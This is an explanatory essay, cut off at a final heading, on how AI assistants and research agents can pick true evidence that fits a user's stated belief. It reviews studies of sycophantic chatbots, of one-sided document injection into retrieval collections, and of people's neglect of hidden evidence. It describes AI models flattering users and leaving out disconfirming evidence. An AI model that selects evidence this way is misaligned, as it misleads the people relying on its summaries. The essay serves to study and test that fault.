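# How AI search and summaries can select evidence that confirms what the user already believes

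## What is belief-confirming selection of evidence?

Belief-confirming selection of evidence means choosing which true material to show someone by how well it fits the hypothesis they already favour. Search engines, chatbots and automated research tools have to leave out most of what they could show, and any of them can select evidence this way. Psychologists have long studied a similar habit in people, called confirmation bias. The machine version matters to every analyst, meaning anyone who uses evidence to judge a question, whether or not they work in an intelligence agency.

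Suppose an analyst suspects that a company is hiding losses. The analyst gives an AI assistant 400 of the company's files, tells it about the suspicion and asks for a summary. The assistant writes three accurate sentences, each with a citation. It reports that in March a finance manager asked to postpone a write-down, an entry that lowers the recorded value of an asset, that by then nobody had revalued the stock in one warehouse for two years, and that a former employee complained that the accounts looked better than the business. The summary omits three other documents in the files: a letter from the outside auditor confirming that the write-down went into the accounts in the right quarter, a revaluation of the warehouse stock from April, and the minutes of a meeting where the board agreed to publish the loss.

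These three documents are disconfirming evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. An analyst who had read them might have dropped the suspicion, or at least asked the company a different question.

### How documents reach the analyst

The assistant first searches a store of documents and fetches those that seem to bear on the request, a step called retrieval. It usually selects them by relevance, meaning how closely a document matches the words or meaning of the request. It then ranks the fetched documents, and those near the bottom often go unread. Relevance is mostly a matter of topic, and the manager's email and the auditor's letter have the same topic. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that common methods of retrieving and re-ranking documents aim for more relevant content and do not constrain which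 side the documents take. The documents the assistant fetches can therefore all be highly relevant and all favour one answer.

Summarization, which condenses long material into a short text, leaves out more. Some omission is unavoidable and is not in itself a fault, but it can do harm even when the user's beliefs play no part. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model condense management's discussion of results in 300 quarterly reports from large American companies to about 4% of its length. Two other models then judged whether the outlook was good, bad or neutral, first from the full text and then from the summary. The judgment changed for 31.5% of the reports, compared with 7.0% when the same model reread the full text. Caveats, comparisons and similar qualifying facts made up 25% of the source but only 9% of the summary. No user had expressed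 a view about any of these companies, whereas in the case of the hidden losses, the omissions depend on what the analyst said.

The assistant may have information about the analyst beyond the one suspicion. Personalization means fitting a system's output to a particular user, using past conversations, a stored profile or a stated role. The profile might record, for example, that the analyst works for a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls.

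Engineers call the combination of these parts retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model then answers from them. A deep research agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads sources over many steps and produces a cited report. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early supporting document can lead an agent to write similar queries, find more supporting results and stop before it finds any counter-evidence.

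### Four faults that resemble it

To help identify belief-confirming selection, a tester can compare what an AI tool selects from the same 400 files for two analysts with opposite suspicions. If one receives the manager's email and the other the auditor's letter, the selection depends on what each analyst suspects. Several better-known faults would not produce this pattern, or would produce it for a different reason.

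The most familiar AI error is hallucination, in which the model states something false, such as describing an email that nobody wrote. A fact-check can catch it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) contrast this with the harm that true examples can do, which they tested in an experiment. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and a chatbot gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the real rule and the wrong guess. With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the sequences came from a fixed list of random even numbers, chosen regardless of the guess. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points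 out of 100 in the unmodified chatbot group and fell by 56.8 in the random group.

The task is abstract, and the chatbot wrote its examples rather than selecting them from an archive. The random group also had the highest dropout rate before the final confidence rating (16.1%), so the difference in discovery is stronger evidence than the difference in confidence. Even so, the examples could all be valid and still keep people from finding the answer.

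Agreement with a wrong verdict is more similar to belief-confirming selection. In this case, the assistant reads the auditor's letter and still tells the analyst that the company is hiding losses. This is the standard form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. Some writers would extend the word to cover selection. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving out relevant alternatives. The response need not contain a factual error. On this definition, the three-sentence summary would be sycophantic if the analyst's remark caused the omissions, even though the assistant never gave a verdict. Li and colleagues warn that tests focused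 mainly on agreement or factual error may miss such cases.

In practice, a model's selection of evidence and its agreement with the user can vary separately. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had language models answer questions by searching small collections of fictional documents. In one condition, the user also named a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. This made two OpenAI models less likely to find any document supporting the right answer. The share of trials in which they found one fell by 55.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 found such documents as often as before, but its accuracy fell by 15.2 points, so the problem was how it used the evidence. Three other Claude models showed no detectable change in either finding these documents or accuracy.

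Xiao and Yu add a caution about the OpenAI models. Their search tool matched keywords, so a query that merely repeated the user's wrong answer would return documents containing it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models preferred confirming evidence or only repeated the user's words. This makes little difference to the analyst, who doesn't see the contrary documents in either case.

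A third possibility is that the collection itself is skewed, perhaps because whoever supplied the 400 files had already removed everything favourable to the company. The assistant could then summarise the remaining files even-handedly and still produce a one-sided summary. To distinguish a skewed collection from skewed selection, Xiao, Wang and colleagues start with the candidate pool, meaning all the documents that a search could have drawn on for a question. They score each document between −1 and +1 according to which side it supports and how strongly, then compare the average for the whole pool with the average for the documents the agent opened. If 100 of the files support the suspicion (+1) and 300 count against it (−1), the pool averages −0.5. An agent that opens twenty files, eighteen of them supporting, has read evidence averaging +0.8. The difference between the averages comes from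 the agent's selection. If the pool also averaged +0.8, there would be no difference, but the analyst could still be wrong about the company. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the pool's average to judge the search and do not claim that it gives the true answer.

Outsiders can also skew a collection on purpose without lying. Yang and colleagues added factually correct but one-sided documents to the collections behind 210 controversial questions. When the additions made up on average 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four language models tested moved towards the favoured side. A rival firm could do the same to our company by publishing many true but unflattering stories about it online. In these cases the attacker chooses which side to favour, whatever the user believes, whereas belief-confirming selection needs no attacker and favours the side the user already believes.

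People sometimes want one-sided evidence. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) gives the example of attorneys, who knowingly argue for one side because that is their job. An assistant that gathers the best evidence for the defence when defence counsel asks for it has done its job. But the analyst in our case asked for a summary of the files, and would reasonably take the result as a guide to what they contain.

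### Three meanings of confirmation bias

Nickerson uses the term confirmation bias only for case-building that people do without being aware of it. Even with this restriction, the term covers at least three different things.

Biased search affects which evidence a person looks for. One form is the positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis only on cases where it predicts a yes. An analyst who asks only for signs of concealment is using this strategy. Biased interpretation comes later, when people read the same evidence differently according to what they believe. Nickerson describes studies by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether it bore on a theory they favoured or one they did not. Biased memory comes later still. Kuhn's participants tended to recall the evidence as more consistent with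 their theories than it had been.

AI search mainly affects the first of these, because a machine does part of the searching. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports an experiment in which people made a visual judgement and could then gather more information before deciding whether to revise it. They sampled more from the option they had already chosen, especially when they were more confident. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. An assistant might therefore remove some of the analyst's bias if it ignored their hypothesis when choosing documents. If it follows the hypothesis instead, it reintroduces the bias, and the analyst has less reason to suspect it because they didn't choose the documents themselves.

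Language models can also interpret evidence with a bias, and in a setting close to the company case this was a larger problem than biased selection. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from large American companies. They told the models to act as a particular kind of investor, such as a short seller, but to score the evidence neutrally from −1 (bad for the company) to +1 (good). The roles shifted the scores, and on average 69% of that shift remained when every role read exactly the same passages.

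Given that result, we should be cautious about claiming that selection explains most of what goes wrong. But Asaad and colleagues retrieved eight passages at a time from a single report, which leaves less room for selection than an archive of 400 files does. They also assigned the role to the assistant, whereas our analyst only mentioned a suspicion. And when an assistant interprets evidence in a biased way, readers can still see that evidence and dispute the interpretation.

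### Why the fault is hard to see

Following an AI summary's citations shows whether each source supports its sentence, but not whether the sources are a fair sample of the available files. In the company case, the analyst would find that the manager's email and the other two sources match the summary, and come away reassured. Automated checks can miss this too. Yang and colleagues note that an accurate restatement of one-sided material can score high on faithfulness, a common measure of how well an answer agrees with the documents the model received.

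Reading the summary closely does not help much either. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models given only a claim and its context could often infer how readers would probably interpret it and what its author intended. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on something the message left out. Finding an omission requires the original. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) uses the originals to check summaries of court opinions written for a particular legal role. Language models extract the facts from the full opinion, label each as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to that role, and check which ones the summary includes. An analyst who did this by hand for 400 files would have to read them all in full, which would leave little need for the summary.

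People also seldom notice when they are missing information. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. Some read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. Those who read one side rated their information just as adequate as those who read both, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 out of 100). The side they read raised or lowered the share recommending a merger by about a third. Some of them then read the missing arguments, but most kept their first recommendation (64% of those who had first read the case for merging and 68% of those who had first read the case against). Together, these two groups then recommended the merger about as often as people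 who had read both sides from the start, but opposite leanings can cancel out in that average.

Warning people that their evidence is one-sided may not stop it from swaying them. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students the background to six legal disputes and, in some cases, one party's arguments. The students had to predict how many of twenty jurors, who had read both parties' arguments, sided with the plaintiff. The researchers told them repeatedly that the jurors had more information than they did. Even so, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Both groups set narrower margins of error than people who had read both sides, but the defendant group's predictions were no more accurate and the plaintiff group's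 were less accurate. The one-sided arguments distorted predictions most in disputes where the jurors were almost evenly divided.

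## Why does a one-sided selection of true evidence mislead a careful reader?

How strongly a document supports a claim depends partly on how it reached the reader, but the reader usually sees only the document. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of how a rational person revises a belief, shows how large the resulting error can be.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. Every piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The reader updates by multiplying the odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An invitation to the company's summer party has a ratio of about 1, because the company would have held the party whether or not it was hiding losses. Diagnostic evidence has a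 ratio far above or far below 1, so it helps the reader tell whether the hypothesis is true.

### Twenty documents

Suppose that twenty of the company's 400 files bear on the analyst's suspicion, and that these files are independent, so none merely repeats another. Each supports the suspicion with probability 2/3 if the company is hiding losses and 1/3 if it is not. A supporting file then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds that the company is hiding losses, while a contrary file has a ratio of 1/2 and halves them.

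Eight of the twenty pieces of evidence support the suspicion and twelve count against it. An analyst who starts at 50% and reads them all doubles the odds eight times and halves them twelve times, ending at odds of 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%.

Now the assistant shows the analyst five of the supporting documents and nothing else. If the analyst takes them at face value, each one doubles the odds, bringing them to 32 to 1, or about 97%. The documents are genuine and the multiplication is correct, but the analyst is wrong to use a ratio of 2 for each document unless the assistant chose that document without regard to its content.

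The analyst should instead ask how likely the assistant was to produce these five documents if the company is hiding losses, and how likely if it is honest. Suppose the analyst knows that the assistant always shows five supporting documents when the pool contains at least that many. If the company is hiding losses, the probability that a pool of twenty contains at least five is above 99.99%. If the company is honest, the probability is still about 85%. The five documents together therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1.18, which should raise the analyst's estimate that the company is hiding losses from 50% to about 54%.

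This analyst avoids the error but learns almost nothing, and cannot work out from these documents the 6% that the whole pool implies. The analyst would learn much more if the filter found too few supporting documents. If it had found only four, the analyst could infer that the other sixteen counted against the suspicion, which gives odds of 1 to 4,096 that the suspicion is correct.

Analysts rarely know how an assistant selects documents, but even a slight suspicion of a filter should make a large difference to their conclusions. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant picked its five documents at random and a 10% chance that it always looks for supporting ones. A random pick would produce five supporting documents 13% of the time if the company is hiding losses and 0.4% of the time if it is not, while a filter would nearly always produce five in either case. The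 analyst should therefore be about 71% confident that the company is hiding losses, rather than the 97% that would be justified if the pick were known to be random. When everything an assistant returns points the same way, that agreement is some evidence of a filter.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths work out what happens when such exchanges continue. In their model, a user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot returns a new example, d₁, and the user updates:

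p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

To update their belief in a hypothesis h, the user multiplies their old belief in h by the probability of the new example if h is true, then divides by a constant so that their beliefs in all the hypotheses add up to 1.

An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and takes its examples from the true process, meaning whatever generates such data in the world. After n examples, the logarithm of the user's belief in h is, apart from that constant:

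log p(h | d₀) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h)

The starting belief contributes one term of fixed size. The other terms accumulate, and for large n their sum approaches n times the average log-probability that h assigns to real data. (With its sign reversed, this average is the cross-entropy between the true process and h.) In the long run, the hypothesis that best predicts real data becomes the most probable, even if it seemed unlikely at the start. If one of the user's hypotheses matches the true process, belief in it approaches 100%.

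A sycophantic chatbot takes its example from p(d | h*), the data to expect if the user's stated hypothesis were true. To find the average effect, Batista and Griffiths consider every hypothesis the user might have stated and every example the chatbot might then have returned. Users state h* with probability p(h* | d₀), so the overall probability of a particular example d₁ is the sum, over all h*, of p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀). But this sum is also the constant by which the user divides when updating. The two cancel, which leaves:

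average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = sum over all d₁ of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1. So the exchange does not change users' beliefs on average, and neither does any later exchange.

In the company case, suppose 600 analysts each start out 50% confident that the company is hiding losses. Half tell the assistant that it is hiding losses, and half tell it that the company is honest. The assistant gives a document supporting the claim of hidden losses to 200 of the 300 suspicious analysts and 100 of the other 300, and everyone else receives a contrary document. Half of the 600 therefore move up to 67% and half move down to 33%, so the average is still 50%. If the company is honest and the assistant had drawn on the true process, only 200 of the 600 would have received a supporting document, and the average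 would have fallen to 44%.

An individual user who keeps stating the same hypothesis h* keeps receiving examples typical of h*, so their belief in h* approaches 100%, just as belief in the truth does with an unbiased chatbot. Whatever the company had done, about 300 of the analysts would eventually be nearly certain that it was hiding losses, and about 300 would be nearly certain that it was honest.

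This result assumes that users update correctly but don't realise that the examples depend on what they said, and that they and the chatbot agree on how probable each example is under each hypothesis. It also assumes that users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, so that people who are 60% sure of something state it 60% of the time. Without this last assumption, average belief can change. If everyone who was 60% sure stated the suspicion, average belief would rise to 64% after a single document, even if the company was honest.

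The chatbot in the model also invents its examples, so it never runs out of them, whereas an assistant searching our twenty documents would run out of supporting ones after eight. But the model's chatbot is less selective than the assistant that showed five supporting documents. When it draws typical examples from the suspicious analyst's hypothesis, it still returns a contrary document a third of the time.

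### Five chatbots and a number rule

The experiment with 557 people tested this prediction. The rule behind 2-4-6 was that all three numbers must be even. Each person used one of five versions of a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

| What the chatbot showed after each guess | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Sequences that fit the rule but broke the person's guess | 14.1% |
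| Sequences of its own choice, with instructions to validate the person enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Sequences that fit both the rule and the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Sequences of its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Average confidence fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences, compared with 56.8 points with random ones. It rose by 9.5 points with confirming sequences, compared with 5.4 points with the unmodified chatbot.

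Batista and Griffiths conclude that the unmodified chatbot behaved like the one instructed to confirm, and they found the two groups equivalent in their tests. But the test for discovery allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, a wide margin for rates of 5.9% and 8.4%.

The researchers had also predicted that fewer people would discover the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones. The difference went in that direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Disconfirming sequences did clearly lower confidence in wrong guesses. Among people who never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points with disconfirming sequences and rose by 10.5 points with confirming ones.

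The random sequences did better than the deliberately contrary ones, and the derivation suggests why. An example chosen to contradict the user still depends on what the user said, so it is as unrepresentative as one chosen to agree. Batista and Griffiths give 2-8-14 as a sequence that would disconfirm "increases by two". But a person who saw it could switch to "increases in equal steps", which is also wrong and which most random sequences of even numbers would break. They don't report a direct test between these two groups, but with about a hundred people in each, a gap of 15 points would rarely arise by chance. An assistant that argues against its user may therefore help less than one that ignores the user's hypothesis when it chooses evidence, though three rounds of a number game are weak evidence for a general rule.

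Dropout was much lower in the confirming group (1.8%) than in the random group, but this is unlikely to explain the difference in discovery rates. Even if a sixth of the random group had dropped out and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25% with them included.

### When it makes sense to look for a yes

The number task comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason gave 29 psychology students the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to discover its rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. The students made up sequences and wrote down their reasons for each one, and Wason told them whether the sequence fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

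Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers went up in twos. Wason counted how many of each student's sequences conflicted with the student's written reasons and how many agreed. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing sequences averaged 1.79 for the students who were right first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. The successful students also tried more sequences before their first announcement, eight on average compared with fewer than four.

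Students did not always change what they did after Wason told them their rule was wrong. In more than half of these cases, their next sequence still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. Even so, 21 of the 29 students eventually found the correct rule, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports a similar habit in language models that played the game themselves.

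Wason took his results to show that people seek confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that the students were using a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a yes. This can be a very good way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong, because the answer may be no.

Suppose that 50 companies out of 1,000 are hiding losses, and that an analyst has a rule of thumb which flags 50 companies, 20 of them correctly. If the analyst investigates a flagged company, there is a 60% chance of finding that it is honest and that the rule has failed. If the analyst investigates one of the 950 unflagged companies, the chance of finding hidden losses that the rule missed is only about 3%. Klayman and Ha show that this is a general pattern. When a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as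 really have the property:

chance that a positive test refutes it ÷ chance that a negative test refutes it = (1 − t) ÷ t

where t is the share of all cases that have the property. In the example t is 5%, so a positive test is 19 times as likely to expose the error. The advantage disappears when the property is present in half of all cases and reverses when it is present in more than half. Klayman and Ha argue that most real investigations concern rare things, such as a disease or a fault. The costs of different errors matter as well. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who seem good, but a doctor who fears missing an infectious disease should check the people who seem healthy.

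Positive tests cannot reveal the error when a hypothesis is too narrow, covering only some of the cases where the true rule holds. Every sequence that goes up in twos is also an increasing sequence, so Wason's students could have tested such sequences indefinitely without getting a no. Klayman and Ha describe a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products, when in fact any visual advertising would work. Running more commercials will never reveal the mistake, because they will all succeed.

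Klayman and Ha also discuss "three even numbers", the rule that Batista and Griffiths later used. The guess "increases by two" only partly overlaps with this rule, since 1-3-5 fits the guess but breaks the rule. People who could propose their own sequences might try 1-3-5, be told it doesn't fit, and drop the guess. People in the chatbot experiment could not do this, because the chatbot supplied every sequence as an example of the rule.

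The same difference separates a one-sided question from a one-sided answer. A request for signs of concealment, like a belief typed into a search engine, can still test the suspicion if the assistant can return evidence against it, such as the auditor's letter. If the assistant selects only evidence that fits the suspicion, the analyst's otherwise reasonable strategy can no longer show that the suspicion is wrong.

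### Do people correct for selection they know about?

A reader who knew about the filter in the twenty-document case could, in principle, have corrected for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people make this kind of correction. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants were paid to estimate their average. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. Those who guessed above then saw all the remaining numbers over 100, and saw lower ones only if there were fewer than three high ones to show. The rule was reversed for those who guessed below. Enke explained this rule to all participants, who had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

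Someone who guessed above 100 can correct for the hidden numbers in one step, by counting each as 70, because they know it must be 50, 70 or 90. In one round, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting the two hidden numbers as 70 each lowers the estimate to 110, but the median answer was 120. The arithmetic was not the obstacle, since the median was 110 in a control group that saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number.

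The average combines two different kinds of people. Across three versions of the task, 53% of participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify their method with some confidence. Of these, 87% either made the full correction or made none, averaging only the numbers on the screen. Six practice estimates with feedback on the true answers did not help.

Enke then asked whether these people found the correction too hard or simply didn't think of the hidden numbers. Many participants still ignored the hidden numbers when the computer chose them at random, which left no bias to correct. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the neglect, although the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. Reminding participants of the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half. These results suggest that the hidden numbers often didn't come to mind. The analyst busy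 digesting a long report full of citations may similarly not think of the evidence it leaves out.

In other experiments, people corrected for hidden evidence better, but only when they knew the exact rule for what was hidden. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, asked 186 students to judge whether 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed every red one but, on average, only one in ten of the blue ones. Students who knew this rule answered 60% in 31.3% of cases, close to the true frequency of a third. Students who knew only that some draws stayed hidden answered 60% in 53.1% of cases, hardly less often than students who had no warning (56.6%).

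The students' confidence also rose from round to round, and it was no lower in the two groups that did not know the rule. Yet many of them saw samples that were almost entirely red, even though they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. More reflective students were, if anything, more likely to treat what they saw as a fair sample. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people fall back on this assumption because they don't know what else to calculate. A strict Bayesian who began almost sure that the sample was random would behave the same way.

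Many of Enke's participants failed even though they knew the rule, perhaps because estimating an average from scattered numbers takes more effort than choosing between three urns. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found that selection neglect also appears when people learn from one another, in an investment game where players could see others' outcomes. The students who knew that something was missing, but not how the computer had made the selection, are probably the most relevant group for users of AI assistants. Every user of a summary is in that position, and a general warning that AI can be one-sided would not explain how the evidence was selected.

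More specific prompts seem to work better. When Brenner and colleagues had some participants rate the likely strength of the absent party's case before predicting the jurors' votes, the one-sided arguments influenced their predictions much less. Like Enke's reminder, the rating task directed attention to the missing evidence.

Many users of real chatbots may not suspect that the evidence they get is one-sided. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had people talk to sycophantic or disagreeable chatbots. The first two experiments covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Short conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A further experiment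 tested the chatbots' praise and their choice of facts separately. The researchers found that the one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while the praise explained why people enjoyed the conversation. People rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

### Would a perfect reasoner be safe?

Better reasoning would prevent many of these errors, though perhaps not all. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of users who follow Bayes' rule perfectly. Each user starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In every round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one of them. Sometimes it reports the one that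 best supports the user's opinion, and otherwise it picks at random. Chandra and colleagues varied how often it favoured the user's opinion, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

Users who took the chatbot to be impartial were the most vulnerable. When the chatbot could make things up and always favoured the user's opinion, half of them became sure of the wrong answer. Restricting it to true evidence made this less common, but it still happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when the restricted chatbot favoured the user's opinion in only one round out of ten.

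Other simulated users knew exactly how the chatbot might flatter them and tried to work out from its replies how often it did. They did much better. When the chatbot could invent evidence, heavy flattery was less dangerous than moderate flattery, because these users soon noticed it and stopped relying on the chatbot. A chatbot limited to true evidence misled them more often than one that could fabricate. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect statistically than invention. The analyst in the twenty-document case was safe because the filter followed a known rule every time, whereas these users faced a filter that operated only some of the time, so its choices were mixed with honest ones.

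Bayes' rule keeps the remaining danger for these well-informed users small. A user who starts out 50% confident in a false claim and has the right model of the chatbot will reach 99% confidence in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the degrees of flattery the user considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very slight increase in risk affects many people when a chatbot has a billion users. They also treat their simulated users as an upper limit on how well real people could resist being misled, and many participants in Enke's and López-Pérez's experiments fell well below that limit.

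## Do search engines narrow what people see, or do people do it themselves?

The chatbots in those simulations fitted their evidence to each user's opinion. For fifteen years, researchers have argued about whether ordinary search engines and social media feeds do much the same. Eli Pariser named this worry in his 2011 book, *The Filter Bubble*. On this view, a website uses people's past behaviour to predict what they like, shows them more of it and gradually cuts them off from other opinions. Two people who entered the same search would get different results, each suited to that person's existing views.

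People can also narrow what they see themselves. Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's beliefs, and it can happen without an algorithm. A person can go straight to a favourite news site, click only on agreeable results, or word a search so that agreeable results come up. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, point out that both explanations predict that partisans will see and choose a lot of news that suits their side. To tell which explanation is right, researchers therefore need to know what the search engine showed people as well as which pages they visited.

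### What Google showed and what people chose

To test for personalization, researchers can run an audit, in which they compare the results of searches that imitate real users. Robertson and colleagues report that earlier studies with fixed sets of queries found that Google returned largely the same news sites, mostly mainstream national ones. But these audits can only estimate what real users see, because real users write their own queries.

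Robertson and colleagues instead recorded real searches. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens during the US elections of 2018 (276 people) and 2020 (459 people). The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which websites they visited by any route. They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans), and compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

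| Gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Google results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites they visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale, the 2020 gap in Google results was about as wide as the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in everything people visited was closer to that between Fox News and Breitbart. These figures come from the study's preprint. The final version, which *Nature* published in 2023, used slightly smaller samples of 275 and 418 people, according to Northeastern University.

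Strong Republicans saw slightly different news from independents in their 2020 search results, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for what people had typed. This is evidence against a filter bubble in Pariser's sense, though people with different beliefs may still get different results if they type different things.

Google may even bring people of different politics to the same news sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compared site audiences on a political scale from 0 to 10. The audiences that came through Google Search were more mixed, with an average variance of 3.59 among a site's visitors, compared with 2.92 among those who came another way.

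Robertson and colleagues scored whole websites, so two articles in the same newspaper, one on the benefits of nuclear power and one on its dangers, would receive the same score. Our analyst could see a normal range of outlets and still read only one side of a particular question, and these scores would not show it.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

People don't type queries to get a social media feed, so the platform has more control over what they see next. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, to measure what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user received 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users received more than 75% of their content from like-minded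 sources. Political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

In an experiment with 23,377 volunteers, Nyhan and colleagues then changed some participants' feeds for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what those participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from the other side rose by less, from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning. The researchers measured eight political attitudes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. They could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

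People also worked against the change. They saw fewer like-minded posts, but were more likely to react to, comment on or share each one they saw.

In a companion experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% on Facebook and 22.1% on Instagram, though from low starting points, while uncivil content on Facebook fell by 43%. Facebook users also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet neither polarization nor political knowledge changed significantly in three months.

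A third experiment from the same project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Scimex reports that people then knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not shift significantly.

Researchers disagree about what Facebook's ranking algorithm normally does. Around the start of November 2020, in the middle of the experiments by Guess and colleagues, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" changes to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to University College Dublin. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes, so readers may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm reduces political misinformation.

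*Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* disputes a different claim, that ranking separates liberals from conservatives. It argues that 2020 Facebook data show no such effect when analysts score individual links instead of whole websites. A site such as YouTube looks politically mixed overall even when many of its videos are highly partisan.

The experiments are good evidence that a less like-minded Facebook feed does little to political attitudes within three months, but weaker evidence that one-sided material is harmless. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it, and they note that increasing it may have an effect of a different size. Their volunteers had also already used Facebook for years and got information from many other places. An analyst who judges a company from one summary has fewer other sources, and probably a less settled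 opinion of the company than most people have of a political party.

### Two experiments on X

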